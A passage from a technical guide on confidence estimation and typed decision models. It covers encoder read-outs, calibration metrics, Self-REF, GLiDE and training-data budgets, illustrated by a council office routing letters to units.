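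The other two designs mostly use encoders, which read the whole input in both directions and produce a vector (a list of numbers) for each token instead of writing. One of them puts a marker token in front of each option. The vector at the marker comes to reflect both the option and the letter, and a small network turns it into a score. Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, works this way. So do the Crivo models that Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained. In his version,

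p(i) = exp f(h_i + e_t) / Σ exp f(h_j + e_t)

where h_i is the vector at the marker of option i, e_t is a learned vector for the type of question, and f is the small network.

The last design, used in Open-Jev, averages the vectors for the words in an option's name and definition. A third party built Open-Jev on the encoder DeBERTa. Averaging gives the definition more direct influence on the score, which may be why Open-Jev is less easily misled than Laya by an option name that contradicts its definition.

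### An encoder that cannot see the order of the options

When an encoder reads all the options in one sequence, their order can affect the answer. In Stekel's tests, reordering the options changed 12 to 23% of the answers from the Crivo models. The office's fixed order makes the answers repeatable, but a different order might have sent some letters elsewhere.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues at the company Softplan built an encoder that sorts court communications among the units of a public legal office. Its answers cannot depend on the order of the options. Their paper, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), uses the term in its title for a model trained for one organisation's decisions and small enough to run on that organisation's own machines. The encoder has 110 million trained parameters, plus a fixed vocabulary table of 197 million.

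Suppose the letter office asks two questions about each letter: which unit should answer it, and whether it is an appeal. The model processes the request as follows:

1. It arranges the request as a tree. The letter (the "state") is the root, the two questions hang below it, and the five possible answers to the first question hang below that question. The criteria for yes and no are part of the second question's own text.
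2. It restricts attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. A mask lets a token use only its own block of text and the blocks above it in the tree. The text of "benefits" can draw on the question and the letter, but not on "housing". The letter can draw only on itself.
3. It numbers the positions along the tree. Each block continues from the end of the block above it. If the letter takes positions 1 to 300, both questions start at 301. If the first question is 20 tokens long, all five possible answers start at 321.
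4. It reads one vector for each possible answer from a marker at the start of that answer's text. A small network without position numbers then compares the answers with each other, and a softmax returns the probabilities.

The order in which the office lists the answers cannot affect their probabilities. The block for "benefits" contains the same words, at the same positions, with the same text above it, whether the office lists it first or last, so its vector is the same. The network that compares the answers has no position numbers, so moving "benefits" up the list only moves its probability to another place in the output.

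Similarly, the second question isn't above the first in the tree, so the first question's blocks can't use it, and removing it changes none of their vectors. The shared positions would be enough to remove the effect of option order, but the mask is needed to keep the questions separate.

Computers round numbers, so the guarantee holds only up to rounding error. When Antunes and colleagues shuffled the options of 905 questions, the model's choice never changed and no probability changed by more than 0.000002. An untrained Qwen3 decoder with 0.6 billion parameters changed its answer on 41% of the same questions. Its accuracy was 28.7% in one order and 28.1% in the other, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Antunes and colleagues also deliberately broke their design, for instance by removing the mask, and checked that the tests then failed.

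Because each question is isolated from the others, the office can add one about eviction without changing how the model sorts any letter. The model can also keep its encoding of each letter, so an extra question takes about a tenth of the time needed to encode the letter. If one answer should depend on another, the office has to link them explicitly, by putting the first answer into a second request or by combining the two in code.

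The model also computes an "adequacy" score for each option before comparing them. Each score is independent of the other options, so all the scores can be low, which the softmax cannot show. This only partly solves the lost-dog problem. In 627 test questions that offered "none of these", the explicit option detected 25% of the cases where it was right, with false alarms in 2.5% of the others. The adequacy score detected 66%, with false alarms in 29%.

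The evidence on accuracy is still limited. On invented organisation charts it had never seen, the encoder routed 37.6% of communications to the right final unit, against 15.2% for keyword search. In a first run on real legal documents of 28 types, it agreed with the language model already in production on 91.2% of them, while a simple classifier based on word counts agreed on 90.2%. The encoder did better on rare types, with a mean F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.75 against the classifier's 0.37. An office with stable units and plenty of labelled letters should try the word-count classifier first.

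### Jev and the models that followed it

Typed decision models drew wide attention when TypeSafe AI released Jev on 15 September 2026. Jev is a hosted service that takes a state and a set of questions with options, and returns probabilities. TypeSafe calls it "neither small nor an LLM". The company claims a new architecture and a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. It reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens. It has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward, and it reports no results on public benchmarks. Using Jev also means sending letters outside the office, so it doesn't replace a model that runs locally.

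Researchers outside the company soon tested Jev. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on typed decision models posted between 19 and 24 September, 22 of which evaluated Jev. These papers largely support the claims about speed and price. Most median response times for single requests were between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and in several studies Jev cost tens to hundreds of times less than the strongest language models.

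Jev was less impressive on accuracy, trailing stronger models by 5.8 points on a contract-reading test and by 14.6 on JudgeBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. Claims that it matched them were often based on tests where nearly every strong model scored close to the maximum, such as one where Jev and several others scored 100 out of 100.

Jev's calibration depended on the task. In a study of detecting alignment failures in AI systems, its ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a pooled figure. An office that measures ECE over all its letters together could miss that a model is overconfident about permits and underconfident about housing.

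The 28 papers mention at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface. In *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control*, Kourtis and Xilouris (2026) compared two of them, Laya and AnyJev, with Jev on decisions in a mobile network. They fine-tuned Laya. AnyJev reads the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to the option letters and averages them over several orders of the options to reduce position bias.

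When Kourtis and Xilouris changed the question, the fine-tuned Laya returned the answer it had learned for the old one in 98 to 99.5% of cases. With a confidence cutoff set on the old question, it acted wrongly on up to 80% of the changed questions. Jev and AnyJev acted wrongly on at most 14.3% and 13.7%, respectively, but Jev was 11 to 29 times slower and AnyJev used an 8-billion-parameter model.

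The cutoff gave no protection because a model that ignores the question has the same confidence whichever question it gets. If the letter office trains an encoder only on "Which unit should answer this letter?" and later asks "Which unit should receive a copy?", the encoder may name the same unit with the same 0.95 confidence. The office should test a fine-tuned model on reworded and changed questions, or let it answer only the question it was trained on.

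### Whether a typed read-out is more accurate

Jev differs from ordinary language models in its training and, according to TypeSafe, in its architecture, so its results can't show what the read-out contributes. A fair test compares a typed model with an ordinary language model whose label probabilities are read in a similar way. Of the 27 papers in the audit that evaluated a model, 21 had no such comparison. Tang and Zheng conclude that the typed read-out has not yet shown an accuracy advantage of its own.

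In the closest comparison, Ren and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to screen phone calls for scams. A model trained to generate its answer reached an AUROC of 0.950, and a matched typed model reached 0.972. Both had an ECE of 0.050 after a fitted correction. The difference between the generative model and an ensemble of three typed models (0.974) was not statistically significant. The researchers also read the generative model's confidence from its token probabilities, so they compared two ways of training a model for this read-out and did not test confidence that a model writes in its answer.

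Other papers in the audit support the same conclusion. Yu and Yao trained models to answer questions about images, and mean accuracy was 76.1% with either a dedicated typed head or the ordinary token scores. Zhou and colleagues found that, with the same weights, the highest-scoring option matched the model's generated answer whenever that answer was valid. All of this work appeared within nine days of Jev's release, and later studies may find an advantage. For now, an office that already runs a small decoder has no good reason to expect more accuracy from a special output layer. Better training examples or a stronger base model is more likely to help.

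### How small the model can be

Stekel trained six Crivo encoders of 17 million to 1 billion parameters for about $80 of rented computing time. He compared them with a DeBERTa classifier on 209 tasks from a public benchmark. He found no meaningful overlap with Crivo's training data for 145 of the tasks. Uniform guessing would get about 33%.

| Model | Parameters | All tasks | Unseen tasks | Median time on a processor |
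|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crivo, smallest | 17 million | 42.8% | 41.4% | 13.5 ms |
| Crivo, mid-sized | 150 million | 47.5% | 44.2% | 97 ms |
| Crivo, largest | 1 billion | 53.9% | 49.6% | 579 ms |
| DeBERTa | 435 million | 41.6% | 41.4% | 728 ms |

The smallest encoder matched a classifier 25 times its size on the unseen tasks and was about 54 times as fast. Stekel treats the results for models of up to 150 million parameters as ties on unseen tasks, because the gains were small and depended on how he averaged them.

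Even the largest model got half the unseen tasks wrong. On these tasks, which were unlike the training data, every Crivo model was more accurate than guessing but so overconfident that its Brier score was slightly worse than that of a uniform guess. An office would need labelled letters before it could rely on a cutoff of 0.8.

Stekel also compared reading all options at once with reading the letter separately for each option. Separate reading removes the effect of option order. At 32 million parameters, it was also more accurate with about the same amount of training computation, but only when training started from a reranker, a model that already scores how well a document matches a query. The difference in accuracy was not significant on unseen tasks. Separate reading was slower on long requests with many options, taking a mean of 59 ms on a graphics processor, compared with 13.7 ms for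 reading all options at once.

Antunes and colleagues found that their tree-shaped encoder learned more than a separate reader given the same amount of computation. But within that budget, the encoder was trained on about 27,600 questions and the separate reader on only 4,300, because the separate reader had to process the text again for every option. Stekel trained both of his readers on the same questions and made about three passes over them with the joint one. Stekel's result is therefore more relevant to an office that is short of labelled letters, while the result from Antunes and colleagues is more relevant to one that is short of computing time.

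### Token probabilities against stated confidence

A decoder can supply both kinds of confidence. Cook and Song compared them in eleven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, without any training, on five sets of texts with 3 to 151 labels. The averages below leave out the two smallest Llama models.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, after the label | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
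| Written five-step verbal scale, after the label | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Token scores of the full labels | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Token scores of single letters | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |

Token scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than anything the models wrote about their confidence, although the verbal scale had the best calibration. Token scores are still the better starting point for deferral, because the office can correct their calibration afterwards, for instance by dividing all the scores by a fitted constant. Recalibrating the verbal scale can't separate right answers from wrong ones that the models also labelled "very confident".

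Individual models can do better than these averages. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.793 and an ECE of 0.053 when scores were taken only where the labels diverge and averaged over those points. On the same texts, Jev had an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086, and its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 75.1% for Qwen. Cook and Song used only English texts and a single prompt for each method.

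These results seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 did better with stated confidence on questions with several correct answers. The token probability on such questions is divided among the correct answers, so each one can have a low probability even if the model is almost certain to give one of them. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed list of units and one right unit per letter. The training may also matter, since Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, while Cook and Song used their models as released.

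Token probabilities also compared well with estimators trained on labelled data. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The confidence signal was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The trained estimator used 1,000 labelled examples per model to predict, from the question's text alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

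On MMLU-Pro, the average token log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.650 to 0.714, against 0.644 to 0.676 for the trained estimators. It was significantly better only on Qwen. The difference was larger on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer questions that the estimators were not trained on. The log-probability averaged 0.782 there, while the trained estimator averaged 0.546, barely better than chance. Nguyen explains that the estimator had learned which kinds of question were easy in MMLU-Pro, whereas the log-probability measures how the model responds to each question.

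He also asked the models, before they answered, whether they were confident they could answer correctly, and read the probability of "yes". This reached only 0.562 to 0.638 on MMLU-Pro, even with relevant reference material added to the prompt, but it was quicker because the model didn't have to produce an answer first.

The average token probability over the whole output would be a poor measure of confidence in a decision record. Most of the record's tokens are field names, which the format dictates, or reasons, which can be worded in many ways. An unusual phrase in a reason would lower the average even if the unit were no less certain of its choice. The office should use only the probabilities of the tokens that determine the choice.

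### What the office gives up

A read-out can't propose an option that nobody put on the list, such as sending a letter to benefits with a copy to housing.

The probabilities replace part of the options field. In the example at the start of this section, the program compared the 0.33 for benefits with the other probabilities when it picked local tax, whereas a written list of options may have played no part in the choice. But the clerk sees only the number, so she has to read the letter to learn that the tenant says she is struggling with the rent.

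The model also cannot work anything out in writing before it chooses. Suppose local tax handles discount claims made within 30 days of the bill, and benefits handles later ones. A model that writes can count the days first, but a typed model has to get the result in a single pass. Some of the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed found typed models weak at multi-step arithmetic, and they suggest that one possible cause is the lack of intermediate computation. For this rule, the office can count the days in ordinary code and add the number to the letter before the model reads it.

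If a written rule connects several answers, code can also combine their probabilities. Antunes and colleagues do this for the urgency of court communications. In the letter office, appeals and imminent evictions go to an officer. If the model gives 0.1 for an appeal and 0.2 for an imminent eviction, the probability that at least one applies is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This assumes the two are independent, which is doubtful because people appeal against evictions. The rule stays visible and the office can change it without retraining the model, but errors in the separate answers carry over into the result.

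### Choosing and combining the two forms

Reading the choice and confidence from probabilities is enough for routine sorting among fixed units. It is fast, and the resulting confidence is usually a better guide to which letters to defer than the confidence the model writes. A written record is worth generating when the model must propose options, when the right answer depends on steps that code can't do beforehand, or when the person who receives the case needs more than the letter and two likely units.

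The office can also use an encoder for every letter and a small decoder only for the letters that the encoder defers. The decoder receives the letter and the two most probable units, and writes the clerk a note with one reason for each unit. This way the office doesn't pay for text that nobody reads. But these reasons had no influence on the encoder's choice, so the clerk's screen should present them as notes on the letter rather than as the encoder's reasons.

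Alternatively, one decoder can write the record while the program reads the confidence from its token probabilities. The result depends on where the program reads them, because the model writes its options before its choice. If it listed only local tax, the probability of local tax in the choice field is likely to be close to 1 even if the letter is ambiguous, since the model is mostly following its own text. Reading the probabilities before the options avoids this, but the confidence then applies to a choice made without the options.

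The office can record both readings on a few hundred checked letters and use the one that more reliably gives right choices higher confidence than wrong ones. If the two readings give different units for the same letter, the program can defer that letter regardless of confidence.

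## Building the training examples

Whether the model writes its confidence or a program reads it from the scores, the number improves only if training shows the model where it goes wrong. The office's archive records which unit dealt with each letter, but not which letters the small model would have missorted. So the developer has to run the model before writing any training records:

1. Run the small model on letters whose right unit the office already knows, once or several times each.
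2. Grade every answer against the archive.
3. Write a target record for each letter, with the options, a choice, and a confidence that reflects how the model did.
4. Fine-tune the model on these records.
5. Run the tuned model on letters it has never seen and grade it again, because fine-tuning changes which letters it gets right.

### Where the confidence target comes from

Suppose the model sorts the tenant's letter eight times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and answers "local tax" six times and "benefits" twice. The target record gives "local tax" as the choice because it was the most common answer. The record's confidence could be a single label marking that choice as right or wrong, or the share of runs that were right. Some developers instead use agreement, which is the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

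| Target | If local tax was right | If benefits was right |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the choice | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs that were right | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among the runs | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A model can learn to state a confidence of 0.7 even when each letter has only a single right-or-wrong label. If ten letters look alike to the model and it gets seven right, stating 0.7 for all ten minimises a proper scoring loss. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains stated confidence from such labels, using a Brier score computed on the model's probabilities for the confidence tokens. This method needs only one run per letter but many letters.

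The share of right runs gives more information per letter, but it is noisy. A model that is right 60% of the time on a letter will get at least six of eight runs right about 32% of the time. Even eight right runs out of eight can't justify a confidence of 0.99. A standard correction, (right runs + 1) / (total runs + 2), gives 0.9 for eight out of eight and 0.7 for six out of eight, both of which are on the office's scale.

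The share also measures something slightly different from the confidence field. Suppose that for each of 100 letters, the model picks one unit in six of eight runs and another unit in the other two, and that the more common pick is right for 90 letters and the less common one for the other 10. The share of right runs averages 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, but the most common answer is right 90% of the time. An office that runs the model without randomness usually gets the most common answer, so a model trained on these shares would be underconfident.

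A stronger model, called the teacher, can also supply the estimate, but its confidence applies to its own answers. Suppose the teacher correctly answers that benefits handles reductions for single adults, with 0.97 confidence, while the small model picks benefits only half the time. If the training records copy the teacher's choice and its 0.97, the small model may learn to write 0.97 after whichever unit it picks. It is safer to have the teacher grade whether the small model's choice is right, and the office should check a sample of those grades.

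### When every run gives the same wrong answer

Agreement between runs can be measured without labels, but it doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently. If the model sends every letter about "council tax reduction" to local tax, although benefits handles them, all eight runs will agree on the wrong department.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using four models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. A measure of disagreement among samples separated right answers from errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or worse. That drop is nearly inevitable because these errors were selected for agreement among samples, but the model's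 own token probabilities also did much worse on them. In the model families they tested, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

A second model can catch some of these repeated errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 repeated one. An office with many unlabelled letters could therefore have a model from another family sort them too, and ask a clerk to label the ones on which the two models disagree.

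Agreement can still be useful if it is corrected. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured how accurate the most common answer was at each level of agreement and used that accuracy, with a little noise added, as the target. If the office finds that unanimous answers are right 95% of the time, the target for each is 0.95. The council-tax letters get 0.95 too, so the confidence is right on average but doesn't reveal that error.

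After this training, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The gains were smaller in medicine and law, which the training did not cover. Accuracy hardly changed, which Steyvers and colleagues expected because they trained the model on its own most common answers, right or wrong. They tested only GPT-4.1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a small model may behave differently.

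### Filling the options field

The same eight runs can supply the options. With five fixed values, the developer only has to count the answers, so local tax and benefits go on the tenant's list. If the model proposes its own options, a program must first group the answers that mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that groups answers if a model trained to recognise implication classifies them as implying each other. "Forward to benefits" and "send this to the benefits team" would form one option. "Send this to benefits and housing" implies both of those answers but does not follow from either, so it stays separate.

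Eight runs will miss some real competitors. A unit that the model picks 10% of the time is missing from 43% of sets of eight runs. For a fixed list, reading the probabilities of all five values before the model writes any options, and keeping those with a probability of at least 0.1, takes less compute and gives a more complete set.

The developer should build the list of options without looking at the right answer. If the developer adds the right unit whenever the model missed it, every training record with a single option will be correct. The model can then learn to state 0.99 confidence whenever it lists only one unit, even when that unit is wrong.

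The developer also should not ask a large model for "two plausible options" on every letter. When there is only one, the large model will add an implausible second option, and the small model will learn to do the same. If the probabilities show only one serious candidate, the training record should contain only that option.

The developer can take the reasons for each unit from runs that ended in that unit, after checking that the letter supports them. The record then combines several runs, but the tuned model will write the whole record in a single run. Its options are best read as a forecast of which units the model might have picked on other runs. The clerk can use this forecast, and the office can check it by running the model on the letter again, but it does not show that the model weighed those units this time.

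### Self-REF: a confidence token after each answer

The developer also has to decide which parts of a record the model should learn to write. If the model sent a letter to the wrong unit, the record has to include that choice, followed by a low confidence. But training on the whole record would also teach the model to make the mistake.

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, solved this with a method they call Self-REF. They applied it to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion:

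1. The original model answers each training question.
2. A program appends a new "confident" token to each right answer and a new "unconfident" token to each wrong one.
3. Fine-tuning leaves the tokens of wrong answers out of the loss. The model reads the wrong answer and learns to put "unconfident" after it, but does not learn to give that answer. Right answers and both confidence tokens stay in the loss.
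4. For a new question, the program reads the probabilities of the two tokens after the answer and computes

confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.24, the confidence is 0.75. The training labels have only two values, but the confidence is continuous, so the office can set a cutoff anywhere.

The training sets had 3,395 to 10,000 questions. For Llama, the ratio of right to wrong answers in them ranged from about 1:1 to 4.5:1. Chuang and colleagues then sent the least confident answers to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and measured how many they had to send before the pair matched the large model's accuracy. These are the shares for the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

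| Questions | Self-REF | Answer probability after ordinary fine-tuning | Written confidence, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 school and professional subjects | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 49% | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| MedQA, medical examinations | 40% | 80% | 100% |

With Mistral as the small model, Self-REF had to send 50 to 75% of the questions to the large model. All these shares are lower than they would be if the large model had also trained on the task, as the small one had. The model in the middle column had the same advantage but still had to defer more than twice as many MMLU questions.

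Self-REF's calibration results on MMLU are hard to reconcile under the usual definitions. Its ECE was 0.040, but its Brier score was 0.320, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. The routing results are better evidence for the method.

Chuang and colleagues also removed the right option from half of the questions in a test set and treated low confidence as a rejection of all the listed options. On both MMLU and OpenbookQA, Self-REF detected more of these questions than the other methods at the same rate of false alarms, although its training contained no such questions. This suggests that the letter office's model would give lower confidence on some lost-dog letters even if it failed to choose "none of these".

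Leaving wrong answers out of the loss improved routing for both small models. The method worked less well on new material. A Llama trained on OpenbookQA had to send 70% of MMLU questions to the large model to match its performance, compared with 39% after training on MMLU. If the office takes on a new kind of letter, it will probably see more deferrals until it trains the model on examples of that kind.

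If the choice in the office's record is wrong, the developer would leave it out of the loss but still train on the options and the confidence. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) is stricter and trains only on the confidence tokens. An optional penalty keeps the model's reasoning and answers close to the original model's.

### GLiDE: learning from a teacher that reasons

Self-REF trains the small model to estimate how often it is right. Learning from a teacher model can also improve the small model's choices. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) trained a family of typed decision models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters to reproduce the answers of models that reason before answering. Their company, Fastino Labs, publishes the weights.

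They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,400 examples of reasoning that had led to the right answer. This teacher then reasoned about roughly 135,000 more questions, and a program recorded the probability the teacher gave each option at the end. Next, they removed the left-to-right restriction from 16 of the model's 64 layers so that it could read the whole request at once. They added an output layer that scores up to 255 options and trained the model to match the probabilities of several teachers, including probabilities reached after reasoning. Further rounds followed, the last with 374,720 examples.

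For the reasoning teacher, the target depends on how sure it is without reasoning. If its direct confidence is at least 0.8, the target is its direct distribution. Otherwise, the target q is the average of the distributions with and without reasoning. The student's probabilities p then minimise

L = −0.3 × log p(right answer) + 0.7 × KL(q‖p)

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives the tenant's letter 0.60 for local tax and 0.40 for benefits directly, but 0.20 and 0.80 after reasoning. The averages are 0.40 and 0.60. If the archive says benefits, the loss for this one letter is lowest when the student gives benefits 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72.

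Copying a teacher's distribution over the options is safer than copying its confidence number. Suppose the student cannot tell two kinds of letter apart, and the teacher gives 0.97 to local tax for one kind and 0.97 to benefits for the other. If both kinds are equally common, a student trained on the distributions does best by giving each unit 0.5, which reflects its uncertainty. A student trained on the confidence number would learn to report 0.97 for both kinds.

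This averaging works less well for facts, because a student can memorise an answer in training but be unable to produce similar ones later. Allahyar and colleagues therefore included "I don't know" as an option on knowledge questions and took its targets from the student's own confidence before the last stage. The resulting 27-billion-parameter model, version 1.2, was still worst calibrated on knowledge, with an ECE of 7.5% compared with 1.8% on language tasks.

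Jev's overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.0% on a public leaderboard with hidden test questions, without any correction fitted afterwards. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 left 68% of them, and 95% of those were right. Smaller versions learned from a later 27-billion-parameter model. The 9-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than Jev and had an ECE of 1.7%, while the 2-billion-parameter version scored much lower and had an ECE of 6.6%.

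It isn't clear how much of this comes from the teachers' probabilities. In a direct comparison, accuracy was 89.2% when training used them and 88.4% when it used right answers alone, but Allahyar and colleagues say this difference is within the variation between training runs. Another company's model has the same base and the same architecture changes but scored 4.9 points lower than version 1.2, so the training as a whole seems to matter.

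GLiDE's student is not given the teacher's reasoning and writes none of its own. A developer who wants a written record may instead fine-tune the small model on the teacher's options and reasons. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to predict each token of that text, but does not make its choice depend on the options. If the word "tax" in a letter is enough to predict the unit, the student can base its choice on that word and separately learn to imitate the teacher's reasons. Its written deliberation may then be fluent but play no part in the decision.

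### Keeping the wrong answers in

Developers often discard training examples with wrong answers, which harms confidence training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence from 5% to 95%. The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. This left nearly all the targets high, so the tuned model stated high confidence almost everywhere, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

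When he put the other 893 questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets rather than practice with the format. But this second experiment was not part of the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run.

The tuned model also gave one of two confidence values on nearly every question. It wrote 95% on about half the questions and was right on 77.1% of them, and it wrote 5% on nearly all the rest and was right on 22.3%. It did this because most of its training targets were at the extremes. The model had got 48% of the training questions right in all ten samples and 36% wrong in all ten. An office whose letters follow the same pattern will get a usable split into two groups, but few examples for the middle of its ten-level scale.

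Adding extra wrong answers can also distort the model's confidence. If the model is right on 80% of letters and the developer balances the training set at one right answer for each wrong one, the average confidence it learns will be near 0.5. The ranking of letters by confidence may stay the same, but the office then has to correct the confidence values using letters in their natural proportions.

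### When the labels go stale

The confidence labels describe the model before fine-tuning. In Cacioli's experiment, accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7% after fine-tuning, so the model would no longer correctly answer many of the questions with a confidence target of 95%. Training on wrong answers does not seem to be the cause, because accuracy fell about as far, to 49.6%, when he trained only on questions with right answers. On a different set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, perhaps partly because the model changed how it wrote its answers.

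The letter office can reduce the problem by training in two stages. The first teaches the model to sort letters and write the record. In the second, the developer grades the tuned model and uses the results to train its confidence, leaving the choice out of the loss. The letters for the second stage must be new to the model, because it would get too many familiar ones right from memory and the confidence targets would be too high. An office with few letters can split them into five parts, train a copy of the model on four, grade it on the fifth, and repeat with a new copy until each part has been used for grading.

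Some letters have a right answer that the model cannot work out. For example, letters mentioning "Form 27" may have gone to permits in the archive, though nothing in their text indicates that they should. Training the model to give that answer with high confidence may teach it to sound certain about other form numbers it doesn't know. The office can put a list of forms in the prompt, or leave the answer out of the loss and train the model to state low confidence.

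Leakage between the training and test letters makes the model look better in testing than it is. Similar letters can end up in both sets, because a tenant may write three times about one bill, or an advice centre may send fifty letters from one template. Antunes and colleagues kept all legal documents from one court case in the same part of their data. In their synthetic texts, they did the same with each phrase and its paraphrases. Allahyar and colleagues searched for near-duplicates, partly by looking for shared sequences of eight words, and removed 3,222 of 377,942 examples before their last training stage.

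### A data budget for 6,000 letters

Suppose the office has 6,000 archived letters and knows which unit finally dealt with each. It groups them by household and by template, then assigns each whole group to one of five sets.

| Letters | Use |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | teach sorting and the form of the record |
| 2,000 | grade the tuned model and train its confidence |
| 500 | compare versions and check for stale labels |
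| 500 | correct the confidence and set the cutoff |
| 1,000 | test the finished system once |

If the tuned model sorts 80% of letters correctly, the second set gives about 1,600 right choices and 400 wrong ones. Running each letter eight times takes 16,000 runs, or about 11 hours at 2.5 seconds per run, which is about the average for the slowest model in Shen's laptop tests. It takes longer if every run writes a full record. The office can start with single labels, which need only 2,000 runs.

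The third set is large enough to detect a change in accuracy as big as the one Cacioli reports, because at 80% accuracy the margin of error on 500 letters is about 3.5 percentage points either way. If accuracy has changed by more than that since grading, the developer should grade the new model and rebuild the confidence targets.

If the model decides 600 of the 1,000 letters in the final test itself and gets 30 wrong, the measured risk is 5%, and the true risk probably lies between about 3.5% and 7%. That may be precise enough for ordinary letters, but not for rare ones. If 2% of letters are appeals, the test set contains about 20. If the model misses two of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so the office should collect older appeals for a separate test. It can also write extra lost-dog letters for the first set, but should keep them out of the last two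 sets, where they would distort the error rates.

An office without a reliable archive might ask a large model to label the letters. The test would then measure how often the small model agrees with the large one, which is also what the 91.2% in Antunes and colleagues' run on real documents measured. So clerks should label at least the last two sets, and two clerks should independently label the same 200 or so letters. If they disagree on 8%, we shouldn't expect any model to match either clerk much more than 92% of the time.

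## Training the confidence with scoring rules

Once a program can grade the model's choices, the developer can score the confidence values the model writes instead of giving it values to copy. Most work of this kind uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same letter, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training with this reward improves accuracy, but the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a record that sends the tenant's letter to the right unit gets a reward of 1 whether it states 0.6 or 0.99.

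### Why a reward for correctness leaves models overconfident

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning on the right answers. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. As the confidence, they took the probability of the token that gives the answer. These are the results on new questions from the same set:

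| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reward for correctness | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| Reward for correctness, adjusted answer token | 73.7% | 0.160 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

The reward for correctness gave the larger gain in accuracy. Nearly all the models' confidence values stayed close to 1, so the slight fall in ECE came mostly from the models being right more often.

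To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses the model already produces, and hardly any of these had moderate confidence. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The models switched to the new answer in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token apparently just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer and is a poor indicator of whether that answer is right.

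In this comparison, only the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before they answered, so the better calibration after supervised fine-tuning may come partly from the lack of reasoning. Either way, an office whose model reasons in writing should test the probability of the final choice before using it as the model's confidence.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own remedy. They leave the answer token out of the reward and train it towards a probability of 1 when the answer is right, and towards equal probabilities for all options when it is wrong. This reduces the overconfidence but, unlike a proper scoring rule, is still biased towards it even in theory. If a model with five options is right half the time, the average target for its chosen answer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, rather than 0.5.

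### The RLCR reward

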